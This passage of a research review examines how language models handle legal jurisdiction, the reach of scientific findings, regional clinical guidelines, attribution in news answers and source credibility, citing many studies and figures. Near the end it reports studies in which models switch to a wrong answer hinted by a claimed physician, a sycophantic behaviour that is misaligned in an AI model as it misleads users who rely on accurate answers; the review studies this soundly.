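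This does not show that the smaller models became better at working out whose law applies. The researchers put all questions based on the same set of facts into either the training data or the test data, so a model could not answer by remembering a question. But each issue had seven sets of facts, so most issues probably appeared in both. A fine-tuned model could have learned which provisions go with each of the 55 issues. A stronger test would leave some issues, or a fourth jurisdiction, out of training.

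### Los Angeles, London and Sydney in 2024

Earlier models were much more accurate about the law of some places than others. Curran and colleagues took 100 problems from a Reddit legal advice forum and removed details that revealed the location. They then told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each problem had occurred in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked them to answer it, cite a law and summarize that law. Lawyers compared the summary with the law's text.

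The lawyers found errors, including minor ones, in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. They found serious errors in 24%, 37% and 46%, respectively.

| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 54.7% | 61.3% | 78.7% |
| Crime and traffic | 41.3% | 54.7% | 68.0% |
| Family | 42.7% | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| Employment | 42.7% | 48.0% | 41.3% |

These rates measure knowledge of local law rather than confusion between places. In one example, a model answered a Sydney question by citing a real New South Wales statute but described a rule that the cited section did not contain. Because the model used the right state's law, this was not a scope error.

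In the Sydney results, every answer that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, which applies only in that state, contained an error, compared with 39% of answers that cited the Fair Work Act, a federal statute that applies across Australia. The models cited each act just over 30 times.

Part of that difference comes from the subject, because housing questions produced the most errors in all three cities. But the models did much worse on housing in Sydney than in Los Angeles, and about as well on employment. A general weakness in state law can't explain the difference, because the laws the models cited most often for Los Angeles were California's own codes, and Los Angeles had the lowest error rate overall.

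These models are now two years old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes. The comparison between places may have stayed accurate longer, but someone would need to repeat the study with newer models to find out.

### Does training data explain the American defaults?

California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, so there are probably many more web pages about California's laws. Curran and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the difference between Los Angeles and Sydney, citing earlier research in which models made more errors about topics that appeared less often in their training text. They could not check this because the developers keep that text private. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, assume the same cause for models' better knowledge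 of US law but don't test it.

The amount of text could also explain which country a model assumes. Only about 8% of Llama 3's training text was in human languages other than English. Wang and Suresh suggest that English phrases such as "income tax" appear most often near the names of American agencies and statutes, while the equivalent Chinese phrases appear near the names of China's. This would explain why the assumed country changes with the language, which a general preference for the United States would not.

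Later training may contribute too. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and if most raters are American, answers that assume American rules may score well. Companies that run models on their own servers can also add hidden instructions, which may include the user's likely location.

Wang and Suresh's study gives some evidence that hidden instructions are not the whole explanation, though they did not design it to separate these causes. They ran three of the seven models on their own machines, where a company's server could not add instructions, and those models showed the same pattern. The US defaults of models from Chinese developers also suggest that the cause is more general than one company's choice of raters. Researchers could test the training-text explanation directly by changing the mix of countries in a model's public training data and retraining the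 model.

### Fifty states at once

A model answering a question about many places has more chances to attach a rule to the wrong one. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* tested this with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, using as its answer key a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile each year. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw's survey tool scored 58%, Lexis+ AI scored 64%, and STARA, a research system that some of the benchmark's researchers had helped build, scored 83%.

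STARA rarely cited the wrong state's law. The researchers checked all 181 cases in which it reported a rule that was missing from the Department of Labor's survey. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the government's lawyers had missed the rule. Of the rest, 44 were errors of reasoning and two came from citing another state's law. STARA searches each state's code separately, which probably keeps most of other states' statutes away from the model.

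Westlaw's tool reported that 41 states define "employer" differently from the federal government, when those states copy the federal thresholds for wages and weeks of work. The tool treated a shared federal standard as a local rule, which is the opposite of presenting California's deadline as national. The question may have contributed to the error. Some states do vary the exemptions for farm or domestic workers, and Westlaw's 300-character limit left little room in the question to specify which differences counted.

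The number of states in a request also affected the answers. The researchers put 24 questions to Lexis+ AI twice, once as part of a survey of all the states and once in groups of three states. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with the smaller groups. The law was the same both times, so much of the problem came from how the tool handled a large survey.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, found a similar weakness in a wider comparison. It reported in October 2025 that AI tools scored an average of 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction. There were only 14 such questions, though all but one participant did significantly worse on them. AI was more accurate than lawyers overall (LawNext, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025), but the lawyers did materially better on fifty-state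 surveys (Mondaq, *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*).

### What other multi-country tests measure

Some newer benchmarks cover more countries but test whether a model can read a court document, not whether it applies local rules. *LEGEX*, for example, tests whether systems can extract facts, such as the amount awarded, from 1,320 civil judgments in 19 jurisdictions.

Ovcharov's benchmark is more relevant to authority. Models read court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, and classify them by the kind of court that issued them or the form they take. In the Dutch task, the model has to tell a judgment from an advisory opinion, which does not decide the case.

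But the answer is often printed in the document. A simple program that searched for the names of the possible answers scored 96% on the Dutch task, where always giving the more common answer would score 50%. Ovcharov then hid those names and retested nine models. One fell from 100% to 52%, which is close to guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 0.1 points. Sonnet 5 could evidently recognize a judgment from the rest of the text, but several models with similar scores on the original documents had relied heavily on the names.

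None of these tests covers a dispute in which a court has to apply another legal system's law, as US federal courts do with state law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar situation in the European Union, where one regulation determines which country's courts can hear a civil case and another determines which country's law governs a contract. A German court may therefore have to decide a contract dispute under California law.

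## Do models also widen claims outside law?

Scientific findings also have limits. A clinical trial tests a particular dose in particular patients for a set number of weeks. A model that omits those limits when reporting the result makes much the same mistake as one that presents California's deposit deadline as national.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Most of the summaries were of abstracts, 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and 100 from medical journals such as *The Lancet*. Some of the models also summarized 100 full clinical articles.

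### Three signs of a wider claim

The researchers looked for three changes between a text and its summary. In the first, a result about a specific or counted group becomes a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category that doesn't say how many members it covers. One of their examples is "Parental warmth is protective." In the second, a past-tense result shifts to the present tense. In the third, a description becomes a recommendation.

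One abstract in the study reported a trial of two drugs that prevent blood clots. Its finding would go through the three changes like this:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Finding | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, those who took aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. |
| Past to present | Among patients who have a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, those who take aspirin have more blood clots within 90 days than those who take enoxaparin. |
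| Specific to generic | Enoxaparin prevents blood clots after joint replacement better than aspirin. |
| Description to recommendation | Surgeons should give enoxaparin instead of aspirin after joint replacement. |

Llama 3.3 70B wrote something close to the generic version. The present tense and the generic both overstate the finding's reach by extending it beyond the patients in the trial. The recommendation also overstates the finding's force, because a surgeon would have to consider bleeding, cost and whether the patient can manage injections, as well as clotting.

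### How often the models did it

Peters and Chin-Yee called a text "generalized" if it contained at least one generic, present-tense result or recommendation. By that standard, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalized. The table shows the share of summaries of those abstracts that were generalized under three prompts: a plain request for a summary, one with an instruction to work step by step, and one with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

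| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |
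| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

The paper concludes that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40% only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064), while ChatGPT-4.5's 41% narrowly met it (p = 0.047).

Asking for accuracy made generalized summaries more likely for every model tested that way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, it roughly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. The prompt may also have led the models to write longer summaries, which have more chances to count as generalized because a single present-tense result is enough.

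Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company. The researchers suspect that training on people's ratings is partly responsible, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, widened claims less than ChatGPT-4o, but this is weak support because the two models probably differed in many other ways.

### What the rates measure

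The headline rates mostly reflect changes in tense. The paper breaks down the older models' results by type of change, and under every prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a generalization equals the number that switched from past to present tense. This follows from the definitions, because generics are in the present tense and recommendations usually are too.

Tense is probably the least misleading of the three changes, and it depends partly on a journal's house style. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 were already generalized, compared with 20 of the medical ones. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo raised the count only to 91 for general science but to 50 for medicine.

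The counts of new generics are a closer measure of scope errors. With the plain request, the older models turned a specific result into a generic in 6.5% (Claude 2) to 26.5% (Llama 2) of their summaries of the 200 abstracts. They also made the opposite change in 6% to 10%. New recommendations appeared in no more than 3%, and some of those barely went beyond the original. One abstract supported the Mediterranean diet for patients with heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it.

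### Compared with human summaries

For the 100 clinical articles, the researchers also had summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles, but the models' summaries were. The odds ratio for generalization in the models' summaries compared with the experts' was 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

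An odds ratio compares odds rather than shares. If *p* is the share of the models' summaries that are generalized and *q* is the share of the experts', then:

Odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

The paper describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which makes the difference sound larger than it is. For example, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts were generalized, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves. That share is 3.25 times as high, but the odds are 1.86 and 0.25, an odds ratio of about 7.4.

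The figure of 4.85 also combines systems with very different results. Judging by the paper's regression results, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its developer interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists. University press offices have reasons to exaggerate and might have done no better than the models.

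### Is a generic just shorthand?

Readers could take "enoxaparin prevents clots" as a generalization with exceptions, just as they don't take "children like sweets" to mean every child. Most people know that a drug doesn't work for everyone, and a summary has to leave something out. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this objection, writing that generics can make science more accessible and that broad conclusions are fine when the evidence supports them. They checked whether the models' claims went beyond the original text, but not whether the broader claims were true.

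Generic statements work as shorthand when the writer and the reader fill in the same missing limits. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret these statements. The models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, more highly than either group of people did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. A model may therefore use a generic because it treats the statement as better supported than its readers would.

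This is evidence of a mismatch, but it doesn't show that readers came away with false beliefs. According to the paper, the models' higher ratings may sometimes be appropriate. But readers can't recover limits that a summary leaves out. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug dulaglutide as effective and safe for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract reported that two specific weekly doses worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A doctor with only the summary wouldn't know that the result covered 26 weeks.

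It is unclear whether models from 2026 still widen claims this much. The newest models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested were available in March 2025. ChatGPT-5's preference for generics suggests that the tendency persisted in later models, but a model that prefers generics may not use them when summarizing a paper.

### One country's guidelines for another country's patients

Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to diagnose and treat a condition, differ between countries even when the evidence is the same. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, which weakens bones. American guidance combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while guidance in German-speaking countries uses a calculator with more than fifty. The paper attributes such differences to social and economic conditions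 and preferences as well as science.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested whether models follow the right region's guidance. They used *BMJ Best Practice*, a medical reference with US and International editions. A language model compared the editions on 82 topics to find real clinical differences, such as a different first-choice drug or diagnostic threshold. The researchers used these differences to build 731 pairs of patient cases, with one version in each pair for each edition.

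Seven of Google's Gemini models wrote a treatment plan for each patient from a prompt that named the region. One of the seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the plans. The table shows the average share that followed the right edition. The first two rows are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| What the models had | US cases | International cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case and the region | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
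| Web search as well | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| The right edition's full text instead of search | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

Search narrowed the gap almost as much as the full text did, but it left many more plans wrong. The models scored lower with the wrong region's edition than with no guidance.

The scores don't show how many of the failed International plans followed American guidance, because a plan can fail for other reasons. However, the researchers saw models use British terms, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, while applying criteria more typical of the United States. This error is hard for a patient to notice because the answer looks local. The International edition also combines British, European and other guidance, including American.

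When the user doesn't name a place, the language of the question can affect medical advice, as it does with legal questions. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found this effect in advice about whether a patient needs emergency care, and recommends stating the patient's country in the prompt. The paper argues that the model can already apply local norms once it has the location. But the study tested only one set of neurological symptoms, and the gap that Bergamaschi and colleagues found remained even when the prompt named the region. A model may learn how a country's emergency care works more easily than it learns the country's exact thresholds for treatment.

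A guideline may also grade the evidence behind each recommendation. Evidence from several large randomized trials usually gets a high grade, and expert opinion a low one. A model that repeats a recommendation without its grade can make an educated guess sound like an established result. Bergamaschi and colleagues' scoring wouldn't reveal this, because it scores a plan's recommended actions. *BMJ Best Practice* relies on expert opinion where evidence is scarce, and a plan that followed such advice could get full marks without mentioning that the advice was based on expert opinion.

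### Opinions and official claims in the news

News reports contain both facts and claims attributed to someone, such as a minister or a campaigner. An assistant that drops the attribution presents the claim as fact, which overstates its authority.

The largest audit of this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025. They found significant problems separating opinion from fact in 6% of answers, with a range from 1% to 17% among the broadcasters. The report's best-known figure, 45%, is the share of answers with any significant problem, including missing links and factual errors.

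In one case, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, though its source was an interview with a Czech politician. In another, Copilot explained the United States' tariff calculations using the White House's account, which several economists had disputed.

Assistants also attributed opinions to the wrong source. Gemini listed SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, although SVT had not criticized him. The test may have encouraged such mistakes, because every question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. The journalists were also judging how assistants treated their own employers' work.

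In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant opinion problem fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% in mid-2025. The two rounds used different versions of some products and slightly different methods, so better models may not explain all of the drop.

The EBU and BBC also published a list of error types, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which includes "inaccurate scope or generalization" but has no entry for a proposal reported as a decision. One of the two examples of inaccurate scope is a clear scope error. ChatGPT gave the UK's count of seven bird flu cases as the count for the UK and Europe, so the number was right but the place was wrong. In the other example, Perplexity reported that Czech law bans surrogacy, when the law neither bans nor permits it. This is closer to a plain falsehood, because there is no ban whose scope could be corrected. The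 audit counted both kinds of error under accuracy, so its figures don't show how common either is.

More recent tests add little on attribution. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but debunking is a different skill from attributing claims. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 audit, along with a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

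Later testing found more errors of reach. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

### How far the comparison with law goes

The idea of reach applies fairly well to science, where the patients, doses and settings studied limit a finding much as jurisdiction limits a statute. But scientists can sometimes justify applying a finding beyond those limits. Swedish doctors can probably learn something useful from a trial in Norway, because their patients' bodies work the same way, whereas a tenant can't learn New York's deposit deadline from California's. Whether a summary overstates a finding's reach is therefore often a matter of degree, and reasonable experts may disagree.

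The legal idea of authority applies less well outside law, because no laboratory or journal can bind another. In Lamond's terms, a scientific finding has only theoretical authority, so its strength depends on the evidence behind it, and a badly designed trial is weak evidence even if a famous journal publishes it.

Repetition and time also affect scientific findings differently from legal rules. Ten trials that agree are stronger evidence than one, while repeating a repealed rule doesn't bring it back into force. A new trial can weaken an older result, but it can't end it on a particular date the way a repeal ends a rule. An effect may also turn out to be real after a journal retracts the paper that described it.

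Clinical guidelines are partly like legal rulings. They have an issuing body, an intended region and dated editions, so a researcher can check which one applies. But they often have no clear ranking. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) collected Canadian guidelines from a national task force, medical societies and provincial bodies in Alberta and British Columbia, none of which has authority over the others as a supreme court does over a trial court. Doctors may also depart from a guideline for good reasons, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes, whereas a trial judge who ignores binding precedent has made a legal error.

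These differences affect what counts as a correct report. A grader can look up the court behind a legal claim and the places it covers, but often has only the original paper's wording to check a scientific claim against. Peters and Chin-Yee used that wording as their standard. If the paper's claim is too broad, a model that repeats it accurately will pass.

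## Do models encode a hierarchy of sources?

When two sources disagree, language models tend to favor government agencies and newspapers over private individuals. Researchers have also found traces of such rankings in models' activations, and have changed models' answers by editing those activations. But these experiments measure the credibility a model assigns to a source. No published study appears to have probed a model for a court's rank or a ruling's legal status, so it is unknown whether models represent legal authority separately from trustworthiness.

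### Which source wins a disagreement

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured the source preferences of 13 open-weight models from four families. To stop the models from relying on what they already knew, the researchers used 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible facts. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, local newspapers, people with ordinary names, and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505.

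Each model saw two tables that disagreed and had to choose answer A or answer B, first without sources and then with them. Source preference (SP) is the change in the probability of A:

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Suppose one table lists 1931 as the year a fictional bridge opened, and another lists 1934. Without sources, the model gives A (1931) a probability of 0.44 and B (1934) a probability of 0.36. The rest goes to other tokens, so the researchers rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 0.55 and 0.45. They then attribute the first table to a government registry and the second to a social media user, and the rescaled probability of A rises to 0.72. The source preference is 0.72 − 0.55 = 0.17, or 17 points in favor of the government. Subtracting the 0.55 removes any preference the model had for 1931 itself. The researchers also ran every pair in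 the opposite order, because models often favor an answer because of its position.

Every model preferred a fact with a source to the same kind of fact without one. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals. Their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.74, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

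The preferences were strictly transitive in all 13 models. A model that sided with government over newspapers, and with newspapers over individuals, also sided with government over individuals. Four kinds of source make six pairings, and random choices would produce a consistent order 37.5% of the time (24 of 64 combinations), so chance could easily explain one transitive model but is unlikely to explain all 13. The simplest explanation is that each kind of source has something like a single score, and the model sides with the source with the higher score.

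The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and newer models that reason first might behave differently. The ranking doesn't seem to come from forcing a choice between two answers, because 11 of the 13 models kept the same order when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered".

### Repetition can reverse the order

The ranking was easy to upset. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media sources in three ways and measured how far the preference moved from its original value:

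| Social media evidence | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

Both kinds of repeated table made every model favor social media. Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, yet it had about five times the effect of adding a second user to a single table, which adds at least some. The models were therefore mostly responding to repeated text. A legal search that returns three copies of a repealed deadline and one copy of the current statute could plausibly mislead a model in the same way.

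Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen copy as the teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimize this quantity:

Loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

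*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalizes the student when a repeated table changes its answer.

The fine-tuned model also received a prompt about credibility. When the researchers paired a government source with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples had used only newspapers and named people as sources, so the training generalized to new kinds of source.

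The fix preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, even if that ranking is wrong. The researchers also tested it on only one model, which originally preferred government sources to social media by just 3.4 points.

### What models say about sources and what they do

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared the answers with the models' earlier choices on 15 contrasts in each of 13 models, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one the model had acted on but significantly stronger. In 38 cases, both preferences were significant but in opposite directions. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B sided with younger people over older ones when facts conflicted, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

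In *The SMeL Test*, a test of media literacy, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap. Every model they tested could correctly identify the better sources. The researchers then gave each model one unreliable document, such as a piece of fan fiction, and a question that the document answered. They told the model to ignore sources that weren't clearly trustworthy and to abstain if it was unsure. Every model still failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable claim almost every time.

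The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and those that reasoned before answering did best. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The gap still matters for testing legal authority, because a model may correctly answer that an Ohio ruling doesn't bind a Texas court and then treat it as binding when drafting a brief.

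### Finding an outlet's reputation inside a model

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) looked for the source of such preferences in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They put the names of eight real outlets on screenshots of six neutral news articles. They then asked the models whether the page was a credible, trustworthy news source, and scored the answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No".

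Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave *The New York Times* a score of +6.32, which makes "Yes" more than 500 times as probable as "No". It gave the *National Enquirer* −4.59, which makes "No" about 100 times as probable as "Yes". The paper is unclear about whether all eight outlets shared a page layout, and differences in layout could explain some of the range. But the *Daily Mail* and the *Enquirer* both had a tabloid layout, and their scores still differed by about six. The model's ranking of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a news-rating site, although eight outlets are too few to estimate the correlation precisely (95% interval 0.26 to 1.00).

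The model processes its input through 28 successive layers. The researchers first trained a probe to separate the trusted outlets from the distrusted ones, and it worked perfectly at every layer, even the first. This result was suspect because a probe can memorize eight names. They then trained a different probe to predict each outlet's credibility score, testing it each time on an outlet left out of training. It did best at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores.

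To find out which layers affected the answer, Liao and Cao used activation patching. They copied the activations at one layer from a *Daily Mail* screenshot into the model's run on an *Enquirer* screenshot, and measured how much of the difference in credibility came with them:

Transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score) / (*Daily Mail* score − *Enquirer* score)

Transfer was close to zero through about the first 60% of the layers and reached 0.37 at layer 19. By layer 21, the patch had changed the answer from "No" to "Yes". InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, showed the same jump at about the same relative depth.

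A trusted outlet's page still scored as credible when the article relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The researchers reduced the influence of the outlet's reputation by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Among badly sourced articles, the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets fell by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44, and the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing quality.

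That result shows that the vector affects credibility, but the 41% is less informative than it looks because the researchers steered only the trusted outlets' pages. Any edit that lowered those pages' credibility would have narrowed the gap. Telling the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet worked better, cutting the effect by 89%.

An outlet's name, logo or web address could each strongly influence the model, while a named author or an authority cited in the article made almost no difference. Nobody has tested whether text models treat courts the same way. If they do, they could respond strongly to "Supreme Court" but only weakly to the fact that the passage comes from a dissent.

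### Information that a model has but may not use

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims in strong or weak wording to test whether the models use the information in their activations. One prompt said "The grass is definitely purple", and another called the same claim an unverified rumor. The researchers call this difference "authority", although it is a difference in how believable the claim sounds.

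They subtracted the average activations for weak wording from those for strong wording, which gave them a direction in the space of activations. Next they swapped the component along that direction between matched prompts, at eight layers, and counted how often the model accepted the false claim. If *p*(strong) and *p*(weak) are the acceptance rates before the swap, their measure is:

Gap closure = [(rise for weak prompts) + (fall for strong prompts)] / [*p*(strong) − *p*(weak)]

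If a model accepts 90% of the strong claims and 10% of the weak ones, and the swap changes these rates to 63% and 37%, gap closure is (27 + 27) / 80, or about 68%. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 68%, Llama 56% and OLMo 30%, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. A complete exchange of the two rates would score 200%, so even in Qwen, each swap produced only about a third of the full change.

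The researchers repeated the test with facts about countries and US states. A direction learned from one set separated strong from weak wording almost perfectly in the other, but swapping activations along it barely changed the model's answers. They edited only one layer at a time, which may partly explain the small effect. Still, a probe for court rank could likewise read the rank correctly from activations that have little effect on the model's legal conclusions.

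Researchers disagree about whether models represent expertise. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models medical exam questions with a wrong hint. The hint misled the models most when it came from a board-certified physician and least when it came from a first-year medical student. But *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's claimed expertise made little difference, and concluded that models "fail to represent authority internally".

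Joswin and colleagues attributed the hint to someone other than the user, while in the earlier experiment users described their own expertise. Shih and colleagues also found that first-person confidence ("I am certain") had almost no effect in Qwen, so models may discount what people say about their own reliability.

Joswin and colleagues could not find a general signal for trusting experts. For each question, they measured how a physician's hint changed the activations. When they added that change to the activations for the same question without the hint, 63% to 82% of answers switched to the hinted one. The average change across questions worked no better than a random vector. This conflicts with the directions that Shih and colleagues found, and the difference may depend on the task. A legal experiment shouldn't assume that one direction will work for every question.

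### Could a model represent a tree of courts?

Courts form roughly a tree, with a supreme court at the top. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent trees at all. They described small trees of numbered nodes to models and asked for the shortest path between two nodes. One probe estimated each node's depth, the number of steps from the top, and another estimated the distance between pairs of nodes.

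Both probes worked well in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Removing the relevant directions from the activations reduced accuracy about as much as removing the same number of the strongest directions. On trees deeper than those used in training, the distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's estimates correlated only weakly with the true values, at about 0.2 to 0.3.

Depth alone would not be enough for law. The Second Circuit is one level above the federal trial court in Colorado, but it doesn't bind that court because it is on a different branch. With distance as well, a simple rule identifies the courts directly above another. Court *a* is above court *b* on the same branch when:

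distance(*a*, *b*) = depth(*b*) − depth(*a*)

The Supreme Court is at depth 0, the circuits are at depth 1, and the trial courts are at depth 2. The rule holds for the Tenth Circuit because it is one step from the Colorado court, which equals their difference in depth (2 − 1 = 1). It fails for the Second Circuit, which also differs in depth by one but is three steps away by way of the Supreme Court.

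A model that represented both quantities would therefore have most of the information it needs to follow vertical precedent in the federal courts. It would need more to handle a circuit bound by its own past decisions, or a federal court applying state law. *H-Probes* doesn't show that models have learned a tree of courts, because the prompts spelled out each tree and the task required the models to use it. The evidence was weaker for math problems, where the hierarchy was in how the solution steps related to each other.

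### Can training teach which sources are reliable?

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that a model can learn how reliable a source is without being told. They fine-tuned a model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. One random string of letters always marked true statements, and another always marked false ones. The model could learn which string was which only by comparing the statements with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data.

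The researchers then trained the model on new statements with no questions to check them against. It learned more from those marked with the reliable string. The difference was small but grew with model size. On one test, the model learned even better from statements marked with a string it had never seen, which the researchers couldn't explain.

Ordinary training text rarely has such a consistent marker, but developers can add one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. The models learned faster, but replacing the addresses with meaningless codes showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while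 document-quality labels made no noticeable difference.

These results show that models can use information about where a text came from, but not that the models trained with web addresses learned which sites to believe. None of the three experiments labeled legal documents with their court, jurisdiction or date, and a reliability label would not supply that information. An overruled opinion and the one that replaced it may come from the same court and the same website.

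### Credibility is not authority

Credibility is how far a source should be believed, while legal authority is whether it must be followed in a given forum. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) makes the related point that a cited source can literally support a claim and still lack the status or scope to control the case.

Credibility alone can explain Schuster and colleagues' results. A government registry is more likely than a stranger online to be right about when a fictional bridge opened, even though nobody is obliged to accept the registry's date. A fixed ranking by prestige would explain the transitive preferences, the agreement between models and the preference for popular sources. A model using such a ranking would also answer many legal questions correctly, because the US Supreme Court is prestigious and its rulings on federal law bind courts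 throughout the country.

Such a ranking fails when the forum changes because it gives each court one score, whereas authority is a relation between two courts, as in the logic of Di Florio and colleagues. For example, the Fourth Circuit should rank above the Sixth for a judge in North Carolina but below it for a judge in Ohio, and a single score per court can't represent both orderings.

The closest existing work on what a model must follow is about instructions. When a developer's system prompt conflicts with a user's request, many developers want the model to follow the system prompt because of who wrote it, not because it is more believable. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as one to answer in a data format and another to answer in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system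 prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

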